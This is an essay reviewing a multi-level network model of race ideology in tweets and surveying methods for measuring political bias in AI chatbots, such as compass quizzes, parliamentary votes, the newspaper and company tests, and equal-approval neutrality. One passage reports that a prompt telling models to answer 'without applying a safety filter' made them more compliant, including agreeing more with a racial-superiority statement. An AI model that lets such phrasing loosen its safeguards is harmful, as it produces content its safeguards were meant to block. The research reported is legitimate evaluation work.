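The ban on direct links between values and beliefs is harder to defend. One value is individualism, the ideal of judging people as individuals and not as members of groups. One belief is that racism is essentially the prejudice of a few bad individuals. These seem closely related, but the model can link them only through an attitude. Some scholars even regard values and attitudes as kinds of belief, which would remove the reason for the ban. Joseph and colleagues accept that real discourse often blurs the boundaries, and say that a fuller study should infer them from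 the data.

### What the model leaves out of ideology

Researchers often study expressed stances, social identities and frames alongside ideology. Joseph and colleagues think that all three shape what people say but that none is part of an ideology.

Expressing a stance is an act, distinct from holding an attitude. Someone might write "I support police reform" out of conviction, to please friends or because an interviewer asked, so inferring their attitude from the sentence requires some account of the setting. The same is true of survey answers, including those that researchers collect from chatbots.

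A social identity is a position or group membership, such as Republican or scientist. The paper defines identities as who people are or feel they are, and ideologies as what they believe or think they should believe. Separating them lets researchers ask how one affects the other. But Boutyline and Vaisey found that identifying as liberal or conservative was the most central node in American belief networks. If people derive many of their opinions from a political identity, a network without that node will link opinions that have only that identity in common. Joseph and colleagues can account for this only partly, by using what people write in their profiles to help predict which ideology they follow.

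To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent. A campaigner can justify police reform or climate policy in the language of social justice. An oil company could use much the same language to oppose a fuel tax, arguing that it hurts poor households, without adopting the campaigner's ideology. Not all researchers separate frames from ideologies this cleanly, but the separation is useful because people with different ideologies can use similar frames.

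### Four kinds of coherence

A set of linked ideas has to be coherent in four ways before Joseph and colleagues will call it an ideology.

The multi-level network model needs a subject matter, an area of social life in which the interests of groups conflict. An ideology can extend beyond that area. Intersectionality, for example, also concerns gender, class and disability, but a study of tweets about race can describe only the part that concerns race.

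An ideology also needs to last, in the sense that a core of concepts and links persists while the rest changes, as in Freeden's account. This is difficult to observe online, because a concept leaves a trace only when somebody expresses it. If tweets about housing reform become rarer, people may have lost interest in the idea, or the news may be about other things. Joseph and colleagues suggest comparing the levels to distinguish these cases. Outside events are the likely reason if values, beliefs and rationalizations all become rarer together, but if only one level changes, the ideology itself has probably changed.

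The levels also differ in how easy they are to identify in a text. Many tweets hint at a value such as equality, but it is often unclear whether the author holds it. Very few cite the redlining maps, but those that do are easy to label. The main practical argument for a multi-level model is that when researchers estimate all the levels together, they can use the frequent but vague signals and the rare but clear ones to correct each other.

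Social coherence is partial. A belief that everyone shares is culture or common sense rather than ideology, since no group can use it against another. Individual followers also never express the whole of an ideology. The political scientist John Zaller's theory of survey answers holds that people receive political messages, accept some of them, and sample from what comes to mind when asked for an opinion. A tweet is a similarly small sample, so a shared ideology becomes visible only across many tweets by many people.

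Finally, the concepts must cohere with one another, though the ideology need not be right about the world. They must be logically coherent, so an ideology can't contain both support for affirmative action and opposition to it. They must also be structurally coherent, with more or stronger links to one another than to concepts outside the ideology.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Joseph and colleagues called the network "attributed", meaning that its nodes and edges had properties such as sign and strength. A negative edge could show that two ideas conflict. The November version drops "attributed" from the definition, removes the discussion of AI systems from the main text, and adds the test on tweets. The edges in that test have a strength but can't be negative, so a conflict between two ideas looks the same as no connection.

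### Tweets, concepts and labels

The tweets come from a larger collection of posts that a panel of about 1.6 million Twitter accounts had retweeted. Researchers had matched the panel accounts to US voter records. Joseph and colleagues used keywords to find tweets about race and sampled from accounts that at least 50 panel members had retweeted. This gave them 62,045 tweets from 607 accounts, sent between 2012 and 2022. Converse would have expected people with such an audience to have unusually well-organised opinions, so the results may not apply to ordinary users.

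The 112 concepts form a codebook, a list of what to look for when labelling the texts. It has 13 values, 28 attitudes, 35 beliefs and 36 rationalizations, and assigns each to one or more of three ideologies: colour-blindness, intersectionality and white supremacy. The researchers first read a sample of tweets from the larger collection and noted the ideas they found. Claude Fable 5.0, a model from the AI company Anthropic, drafted the list from these notes, and after several rounds the researchers settled the final version by hand. Support for a policy and opposition to it are separate concepts, as in ResIN.

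GPT OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model that can run on a single graphics card, extracted the concepts from the tweets. For each tweet, it received the whole codebook and returned the concepts that the tweet expressed, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

A tweet can mention an idea without endorsing it, so the prompt asked for two further labels. One records whether the tweet states the author's own thinking or someone else's, and the other whether it supports or rejects the idea. The prompt includes worked examples:

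- A tweet that calls affirmative action unfair and wants to scrap it gets "author" and "support" for opposition to affirmative action.
- A tweet that accuses Joe Biden of ties to the Ku Klux Klan gets "other" and "reject" for racial superiority, because its author attributes the idea to an opponent as a charge against him.
- A tweet that denies that segregation ended too long ago to explain inequality gets "author" and "reject", because the codebook has no separate entry for the opposite view.

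A concept counts as held only when its label combines "author" with "support". Of the 73,112 labels, 58,815 (80.4 per cent) have this combination, which is slightly less than one held concept per tweet. The statistical model excludes the other labels.

The distinction avoids attributing racist ideas to people who quote them in order to condemn them. But it also discards useful evidence, since an account's repeated attacks on colour-blind arguments reveal a good deal about its own position. Anyone who wanted to use the discarded labels would first have to resolve an ambiguity in the prompt. The prompt defines "other" with "support" as reporting someone's position approvingly, but one example gives this label to a tweet that disapprovingly calls a bomber a hardcore white supremacist.

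### From labels to a network

The statistical model estimates which concepts each ideology promotes, how far each account follows each ideology, and which concepts go together. It isn't given the codebook's assignment of concepts to ideologies. Instead, Joseph and colleagues pin three accounts to each ideology, fixing those accounts' membership in advance. The three for colour-blindness include the commentator Candace Owens, and the three for intersectionality include the activist DeRay Mckesson. The six pinned accounts for these two ideologies supply 8,245 tweets, about 13 per cent of the total, and nearly half of those are Mckesson's.

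The rate r at which an account expresses a concept follows from

log r = m + Σθη + μ.

Here m is the logarithm of the concept's base rate, which is how often it appears across all the tweets. η (eta) describes how much an ideology raises or lowers the use of that concept, and is zero if the ideology takes no position on it. θ (theta) is the account's membership in an ideology, not its left–right position as in the item response model. An account's memberships, together with a share for speech that has no ideology, add up to one. The sign Σ means adding up θ times η over all the ideologies. The last term, μ (mu), raises or lowers all of an account's rates together, because some accounts express more concepts than others.

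The highest η in the test is 1.79, which links colour-blindness to the attitude of favouring a shared national identity over subgroup identities. If an account has a colour-blind membership of 0.8, μ is zero and no other ideology affects this attitude, the logarithm of the rate rises by 0.8 × 1.79, or about 1.43. Since e^1.43 is about 4.2, the account expresses the attitude at about 4.2 times the base rate. If 1 in 100 of all tweets expressed it, about 4 in 100 of this account's tweets would. With a membership of 0.2, the account would express it at only 1.4 times the base rate.

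An ideology can also have several facets, which share one network but each have their own values of η. This lets the model represent specialists, such as an intersectional activist who tweets almost entirely about policing.

The links come from pairs of concepts. For each account, the researchers pair every tweet with every tweet from the same year and count how often one expresses concept u while the other expresses concept v. The model expects this count to be

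A = N × rᵤ × rᵥ × e^Ω, where Ω = W₀ + ΣθW.

N is the number of pairs of tweets, so N × rᵤ × rᵥ is the expected count if the two concepts are unconnected. Ω (omega) accounts for any excess over that count. W₀ is a link between the concepts that holds for every account, and Joseph and colleagues interpret it as shared culture. W is a link specific to one ideology and affects an account in proportion to the account's membership in that ideology.

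Suppose an account sends 100 tweets in a year. That makes 10,000 pairs, counting both orders and each tweet's pairing with itself. If the model's rates for concepts u and v are 0.04 and 0.05, those rates give an expected count of 20 co-occurrences. If 8 of the tweets express u and 7 express v, the observed count is 56, which is 2.8 times as high. An Ω of 1.03 would explain this difference, since e^1.03 is about 2.8. For an account with a membership of 0.8, a cultural link of 0.23 and an ideological link of 1.0 would give that Ω, since 0.23 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.03. The real estimates combine data from all the accounts, and a penalty sets many weak links to zero.

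The count of 56 is 8 times 7, and it would be the same whether or not any tweet mentioned both ideas. So a link means that an ideology's followers express both concepts in the same year more than the model's rates predict. It isn't evidence that people use one concept to justify the other, even when it connects a rationalization to a belief. Leifeld's concept networks have the same weakness, but it is more serious here because the names of the levels imply reasons. The researchers could have counted only concepts that appear in the same tweet, but tweets contain fewer than one held concept on average, so this would have left far fewer pairs.

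The coherence ratio then tests whether an ideology's concepts belong together:

C = (total weight of links between two concepts inside the ideology) / (total weight of links between a concept inside and a concept outside).

A concept is inside the ideology if its η is above zero. If the links inside the ideology add up to 30 and the links that cross its boundary add up to 12, C is 30/12, or 2.5. To see whether such a value could arise by chance, the researchers draw 1,000 random sets of concepts with the same mix of levels and similar total link weights, and calculate C for each. An ideology passes if its C is higher than almost all of the random values (p < .01).

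This is the only one of the four kinds of coherence that the test could show to be absent. The keywords guarantee a common subject matter. The model assumes that accounts share ideologies and that each ideology stays the same for the whole period. The researchers rule out contradictory attitudes by fixing the link between them at zero.

### What the test found

Joseph and colleagues fitted the model in seven settings and judged each by four criteria. The first was the coherence ratio, and the second was how well the model predicted a random, held-out tenth of each account's tweets. The third was the percentage of accounts that leaned mostly towards each ideology, since an ideology without followers suggests that the model has failed. The fourth was how well the model matched concepts to ideologies as the codebook does. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a concept on the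 codebook's list for an ideology has a higher η than a concept that isn't on it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect match gives 1.

| Setting | Held-out error (lower is better) | AUC | Accounts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideologies, one facet each | 21,680 | .878 | Colour-blind 36, intersectional 64 |
| Two ideologies, two facets each | 21,468 | .812 | Colour-blind 45, intersectional 55 |
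| Two ideologies, three facets each | 21,512 | .728 | Colour-blind 93, intersectional 7 |
| White supremacy added, one facet each | 21,729 | .769 | Colour-blind 0, white supremacist 28, intersectional 72 |
| White supremacy added, two facets each | 21,542 | .717 | Colour-blind 86, white supremacist 0, intersectional 14 |
| Unnamed third ideology added, two facets each | 21,463 | .696 | Colour-blind 96, intersectional 4, unnamed 0 |

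The researchers prefer the simplest setting, with two ideologies and one facet each. It has the highest AUC, and both ideologies pass the coherence test and have followers. With only three pinned accounts on each side, the model put most of the concepts where the researchers expected them.

Four of the other settings in the table predicted the held-out tweets better, but by no more than about 1 per cent, which is a small loss for a model that people can interpret. Topic models, which sort the words of a collection of texts into themes, are closely related to this model. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) found in *Reading Tea Leaves* that topic models that predict new text better can produce themes that make less sense to human readers. The comparison is limited because Chang and colleagues asked people to judge the themes, while the AUC measures agreement with the researchers' own codebook.

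The percentages of accounts are a bigger problem. Going from one facet to three raises the share classed as colour-blind from 36% to 93%. The number of facets is a technical choice and shouldn't change the result this much. The 36/64 split therefore depends on one setting and is weak evidence about Twitter.

No setting produced three coherent ideologies that all had followers. When the researchers added white supremacy, either it or colour-blindness lost essentially all its accounts. They point out that white supremacist content is rare on Twitter. Another possible reason is that the codebook lists 17 concepts, including opposition to affirmative action and to reparations, under both ideologies. This overlap may also affect the preferred setting. The colour-blind network there has 58 concepts, but the codebook lists only 40 under colour-blindness, so at least 18 come from the other lists.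 Some white supremacist ideas may have ended up in this network because the model had no separate ideology for them.

The researchers included the unnamed third ideology to find something they hadn't thought of, and it attracted no accounts. This is weak evidence that no other ideology was present, because every concept in the codebook was chosen to represent one of the three named ideologies. An ideology built from other ideas would have been very hard to detect. Joseph and colleagues make a related point about the AUC, noting that the model only had to sort the concepts, not discover them.

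In the intersectionality network, the three concepts with the highest η are all values: collective liberation, justice as the redress of structural inequality, and solidarity across marginalised groups. In the colour-blindness network, they are an attitude (favouring a shared national identity) and two beliefs (that race-consciousness itself causes division and that race is a superficial trait).

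Among colour-blind values, 32 per cent of the possible links are present, compared with 4.8 per cent among intersectional values. Among beliefs, the figures are 11 per cent for colour-blindness and 32 per cent for intersectionality. Although intersectional accounts stand out most for their values, their network is densest among their beliefs. Neither a left–right score nor a list of each side's favourite ideas captures how densely those ideas are linked.

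One or two extra links could change this comparison considerably, because seven values have only 21 possible links between them, so each link counts for 4.8 per cent. The paper gives no margin of error for any of these figures. The uncertainty of the links is hard to calculate because the model uses the same tweets twice, once for the rates and once for the pairs.

Rationalizations have almost no links. Joseph and colleagues attribute this to how rarely people express them and to the size of the dataset. In practice, the network had three working levels, and the test couldn't show whether rare but clear rationalizations help to interpret frequent but vague values.

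In an extra analysis, the researchers searched the accounts' profiles, rather than their tweets, for eleven themes and estimated how each was related to the two ideologies. The 61 profiles with slogans of Donald Trump's MAGA movement leaned most towards colour-blindness. The 23 that mentioned Black Lives Matter and the 35 that gave pronouns leaned most towards intersectionality. None of the pinned accounts matched any of the themes, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect the positions the researchers had set for those accounts.

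The model may not have moved far from a left–right score. With only two ideologies, an account's memberships come close to a position on a line, with MAGA near one end and Black Lives Matter near the other. However, the 24 profiles with words such as "liberal", "progressive" or "Democrat" leaned toward neither end, which would be surprising if the line were just left and right. But 24 profiles is a small sample, and again there is no margin of error.

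None of the seven settings includes a left–right score, so they don't directly test whether the model predicts held-out tweets better than such a score does. Joseph and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that the left–right model is "difficult to improve upon" for researchers who need a general measure of ideology in the United States, and they regard the two approaches as complements.

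### How far to trust the labels

All of the test's results depend on the extractor, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Joseph and colleagues say that extractor error could have caused any of the results, and they offer the test as an example of how to use the framework rather than as findings about race.

Two papers give good reasons to take that warning seriously. Halterman (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, notes that there is little evidence on whether language models faithfully follow political scientists' codebooks without training for the task. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how labelling errors affect conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models they tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses,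 and labels from small models did so for half. For some models, the figure was over 65 per cent on tasks that involved ideology or frames. Differences in prompt wording accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in this risk, so a better prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

Labelling errors often lean in one direction, so they cancel out less than random errors would. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets that people had already labelled. In a set where 67.5 per cent of the tweets opposed abortion, the models put the share at between 28 and 44 per cent, mostly because they labelled too many tweets as taking no position. On hate speech, one model labelled 60 per cent of the harmless tweets as hateful. Another estimated the share of hateful tweets exactly right, at 43 per cent, but only because it missed as many hateful tweets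 as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. GPT OSS 20B is larger and newer and may do better, but a similar bias could easily make one ideology's concepts look rarer or less connected than they are.

Joseph and colleagues reply that the AUC of .878 shows that the extractor worked at least reasonably well. It does rule out labels that are mostly noise. But an extractor would also produce a high AUC if it recognised which side an author was on and then picked almost any concept from that side's list. The link densities depend on the particular concepts picked, so the AUC can't show that the densities are accurate.

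One of the extractor's errors shows how hard the task is. A prominent advocate of intersectionality tweeted: "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real." The extractor confidently labelled this as the colour-blind belief that race is superficial and reveals nothing about a person's worth or abilities. The advocate more likely meant that race has no basis in biology but still shapes people's lives, which is close to an intersectional belief in the codebook. *Not all beliefs against focusing on race are the same* (Chang, 2019) describes a similar ambiguity in research with people. Many studies found that people who want society to focus less on race show more racial bias, while others found the opposite. Chang suggests that the difference may depend on whether people think of race as a social reality or as an essence.

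The statistical model did better than the extractor on this tweet. Based on the account's other posts, it put the chance of the colour-blind belief near zero. Joseph and colleagues propose using such disagreements to decide which labels people should check first, then correcting the estimates with the checked labels. This would efficiently find errors that go against an account's usual views, but it would miss errors that match them, such as when the extractor wrongly finds a colour-blind belief in a tweet by someone who usually expresses that belief. People would therefore also need to check a random sample of tweets.

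## How are AI systems scored on politics today?

People who score AI systems on politics use much simpler methods than the multi-level network. Some have a model fill in a questionnaire or vote on parliamentary motions, then convert its choices into a position on one or two scales. Others have the model write an answer, and a person or a second model judges whether it favours a side. The same system can look strongly left-leaning by one method and close to neutral by another.

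### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz from 2001 with 62 statements. Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website returns two scores between −10 and +10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Several early studies gave the test to chatbots and placed them in the libertarian-left quarter. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

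Röttger and colleagues questioned the method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between four options, and the paper found that models gave different answers when they could answer in their own words. The answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how large these effects are. The website doesn't publish its scoring rule, so they submitted 372 sets of random answers, recorded the scores and worked out how much each answer counts. They held back 50 of these sets as a check, and on those their reconstruction was off by about 0.003 points.

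Eighteen statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, on whether a free market needs limits on monopolies, affects neither. Moving from one extreme option to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per economic statement and the social score by an average of 0.47 points per social statement. Someone who answered at random would score zero on average, but a single attempt would typically land about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. An economic score of −2 from one run is therefore weak evidence of a leaning.

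To remove this source of noise, Debevc and colleagues read off the probability that a model assigns to each option and calculated the expected score. For illustration, suppose the four options on a statement are worth −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 points, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The statement then contributes

0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16 points.

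One study tested eight open models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. For each model, it sampled 300 set-ups that differed in language, instructions, introductory text, and the order and labels of the options. The larger models leaned libertarian-left on average. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is noticeable but rarely enough to move a large model to the opposite corner.

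The order of the options can matter much more. A model that always picked the first option in the usual order would score zero on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it would look clearly authoritarian even though its answers didn't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by reversing the order of the options and of their labels. After this correction, a model that answers at random, or only by an option's position or label, ends up at the centre and looks moderate. A model that agrees with every statement could still land towards an edge of the compass.

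The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, and 50 per cent of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70 per cent on both axes. When the researchers told that model to be a centrist, its answers pointed in much the same directions as before, but it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" far less often. A score near zero can therefore come from a model whose answers don't depend on the questions, one whose strong answers cancel out, or one whose answers lean consistently to one side, but mildly.

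One of the introductory texts instructed the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this text raised their average agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. It also raised agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 steps, so it probably made the models more compliant rather than more racist.

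A compass score may also predict little about what a model does on other tasks. Asking the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a supporter of laissez-faire economics moved its economic score from −2.73 to +6.94. Yet when Debevc and colleagues gave models political personas and had them detect hate speech, the personas only modestly changed the probability the models gave that a text was hateful. The study tested one task on fairly small models, but a shift of almost 10 points should ideally come with a larger change in behaviour.

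The centre of the compass also has no fixed political meaning, because nobody has shown that zero is the average view in any country. Researchers in Denmark partly avoided this problem by using statements from the 2022 and 2026 election candidate tests, which are quizzes that let voters compare themselves with real candidates. They placed the chatbots' answers on two dimensions, economic left–right and libertarian–authoritarian, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

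### Parliamentary votes

Votes in parliament connect the scale to real parties more directly. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, along with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They gave models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it, and told the models to answer "for" or "against". On the Spanish motions, models could also abstain.

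The scale comes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. One dimension is economic left–right. The other, known as GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The researchers used a method called partial least squares to learn how votes relate to these ratings. In its simplest form,

position = c + b(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …),

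where each v is a vote, coded +1 for and −1 against, each w is the weight of that vote, and b and c convert the sum to the experts' scale. Unlike principal component analysis, which would use only the votes, partial least squares chooses weights that make the sum vary as closely as possible with the experts' ratings. The researchers then entered each AI model's votes into the same formula. To test the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes, which recovered 81 to 97 per cent of the variation.

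In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with far-right parties. Their positions on the map were less clearly left-wing in the Netherlands, where they scored about 4 to 6 on the economic dimension and 5 to 6 on GAL–TAN, on scales from 0 to 10. The progressive Dutch parties scored about 1 to 2 on GAL–TAN. The models were therefore close to the Christian Democrats on culture, even though they most often voted with the left.

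One possible explanation is that the formula was fitted only to parties, which vote in disciplined blocs. A model with a mixed voting record may end up near the middle because its votes match no bloc well. Agreement rates, meanwhile, can't distinguish a political leaning from a habit of answering "for", because a model with that habit will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions.

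Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name changes the vote. They compared a model's support for the same motions with and without the name:

index = (share supported with the party's name − share supported without it) × 100%.

If a model supported 60 per cent of motions with no name attached and 52 per cent when the prompt attributed them to Spain's far-right Vox, the index for Vox would be −8 per cent. Most models became less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. Exceptions included a Mistral model that became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party. The tested models are all old by now, but the experiment shows that a model may react to who proposes a policy as well as to the policy itself, which a compass score can't show.

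### Judging what chatbots write

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* published a test in which chatbots wrote short answers to political questions. The newspaper said researchers had designed the questions to cover hot-button issues, as quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The test measured how often each chatbot gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

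The newspaper limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed this and other constraints step by step. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
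| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Without any of the newspaper's instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

The replication got similar results to the newspaper's when it used the same instructions, so the differences come mostly from the set-up. The other instructions included writing at a ninth-grade level and not giving "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided answers, although the differences in that part of the experiment were within the margin of error.

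The last row depends on which questions count as real disputes between the parties. The newspaper asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer. Most Republicans would also say no, so a chatbot that says no isn't siding with Democrats. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter is reasonable, but a chatbot's score would change whenever opinion within a party crossed the threshold.

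A reader of the post objected that the newspaper's measure would be inadequate under any constraints. A chatbot could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. This is a real possibility, because AI judges in the replication found at least a slight leftward preference in 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the filtered questions, although only 21.1 per cent of its answers failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share with a leftward preference was 29.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 therefore usually presents both sides and usually prefers the left, so measuring only one of these tendencies would miss the other.

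Another approach is to measure perceived slant by asking ordinary readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed people chatbot answers and asked whether each one favoured Democrats or Republicans. People saw most models as leaning left, and later studies found the same. With this method, researchers don't have to decide which arguments are left-wing. However, it measures how an answer comes across to Americans at a particular time, and a flat refusal to answer could be rated perfectly neutral.

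### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests that come closer to measuring good conduct than a position on a left–right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

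A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In October 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal prompts.

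This score doesn't measure which political side a chatbot favours. A chatbot that flattered every user's politics could score the same as one that always favoured liberals, although the two would affect public debate very differently. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

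Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers in pairs. The model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and another for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the results in November 2025 were:

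| Model | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

In separate measures, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers and Llama 4 in 31 per cent. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their companies' standing instructions and the GPT and Gemini models did not. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness.

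Anthropic's use of its own model to grade its own products invites suspicion. It checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two models agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also notes that Claude seems to give more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers match in substance and presentation.

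The more important limitation is that paired prompts mostly test whether a model will help both sides when asked. A skilled speechwriter can do this for any party and still have strong opinions. The test includes some requests for the model's opinion, but a high score is only weak evidence about the model's default stance, the one it takes when a user asks a neutral question. Gemini did well on both Anthropic's test and the newspaper's. Grok scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's, but a later version leaned left on the newspaper's. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

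### Neutrality as equal approval

All of these tests need some idea of what a neutral answer would be, and most leave it vague. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a definition called maximum equal approval. An answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on every side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

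Stray rejects the alternative of training a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions, because people sometimes should change their minds. To prevent this, the chatbot would have to hide good arguments or even lie. Equal approval allows persuasion, provided that people on both sides think the answer treats them fairly.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) stated the definition mathematically and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval on each side, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer has higher approval on one side without having lower approval on the other. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

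They used 20 American issues with ten questions on each, adapted from posts on Reddit. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing where it came from. These are some of the average approval scores:

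| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The table shows why the definition has two parts. Grok's default answers have a gap of only 0.01, so they would count as neutral if lean were the only test. But people on both sides preferred the balanced answers, so Grok's are not on the frontier. The actual comparison was issue by issue, and the balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues.

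Grok's small average gap is also a poor measure of its politics, at least on race and gender, because it combines leanings in both directions. Its answers were more popular with liberals on affirmative action and abortion, and more popular with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes.

When people got a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, their approval fell by less than 10 per cent on average in each political group, though conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26 per cent. Some participants objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

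That objection is stronger for questions of fact. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, so they would ask whether people favour a carbon tax but not whether the climate is changing. If many people on one side reject a well-established finding, the answer with the most equal approval might play it down. Stray and colleagues expect readers on opposing sides to rate inaccurate answers lower, but they haven't tested this. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Equal approval seems a good approximation for disputes about values, partly because anyone can check it by repeating the survey.

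### Which methods assume two sides

| Method | Sides or dimensions that the designers fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | Two axes, the same for every country |
| Parliamentary votes | Two axes, based on expert ratings of many parties |
| Washington Post test | Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments |
| Perceived slant | Democrats and Republicans |
| OpenAI's test | Liberal and conservative prompts, but a score without direction |
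| Anthropic's test | Two opposing perspectives on each topic |
| Maximum equal approval | Separate sides for each issue, usually two |

Stray and colleagues tested how well a single liberal–conservative axis described their participants' positions. In a principal component analysis, this axis was the most important one, but positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and many participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Defining the sides separately for each issue avoids having to place these people on a single axis. The definition also extends to three or more groups, although the study used only two.

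Even then, each side is a group of people who share a stance, whatever their reasons. An answer on affirmative action that appealed to equal rules for everyone might please opponents who want colour-blind policy and annoy white supremacist opponents, but the score would show only the opponents' average approval.

### US purchasing rules

Companies now have a commercial reason to care about these measures. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers should not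 deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

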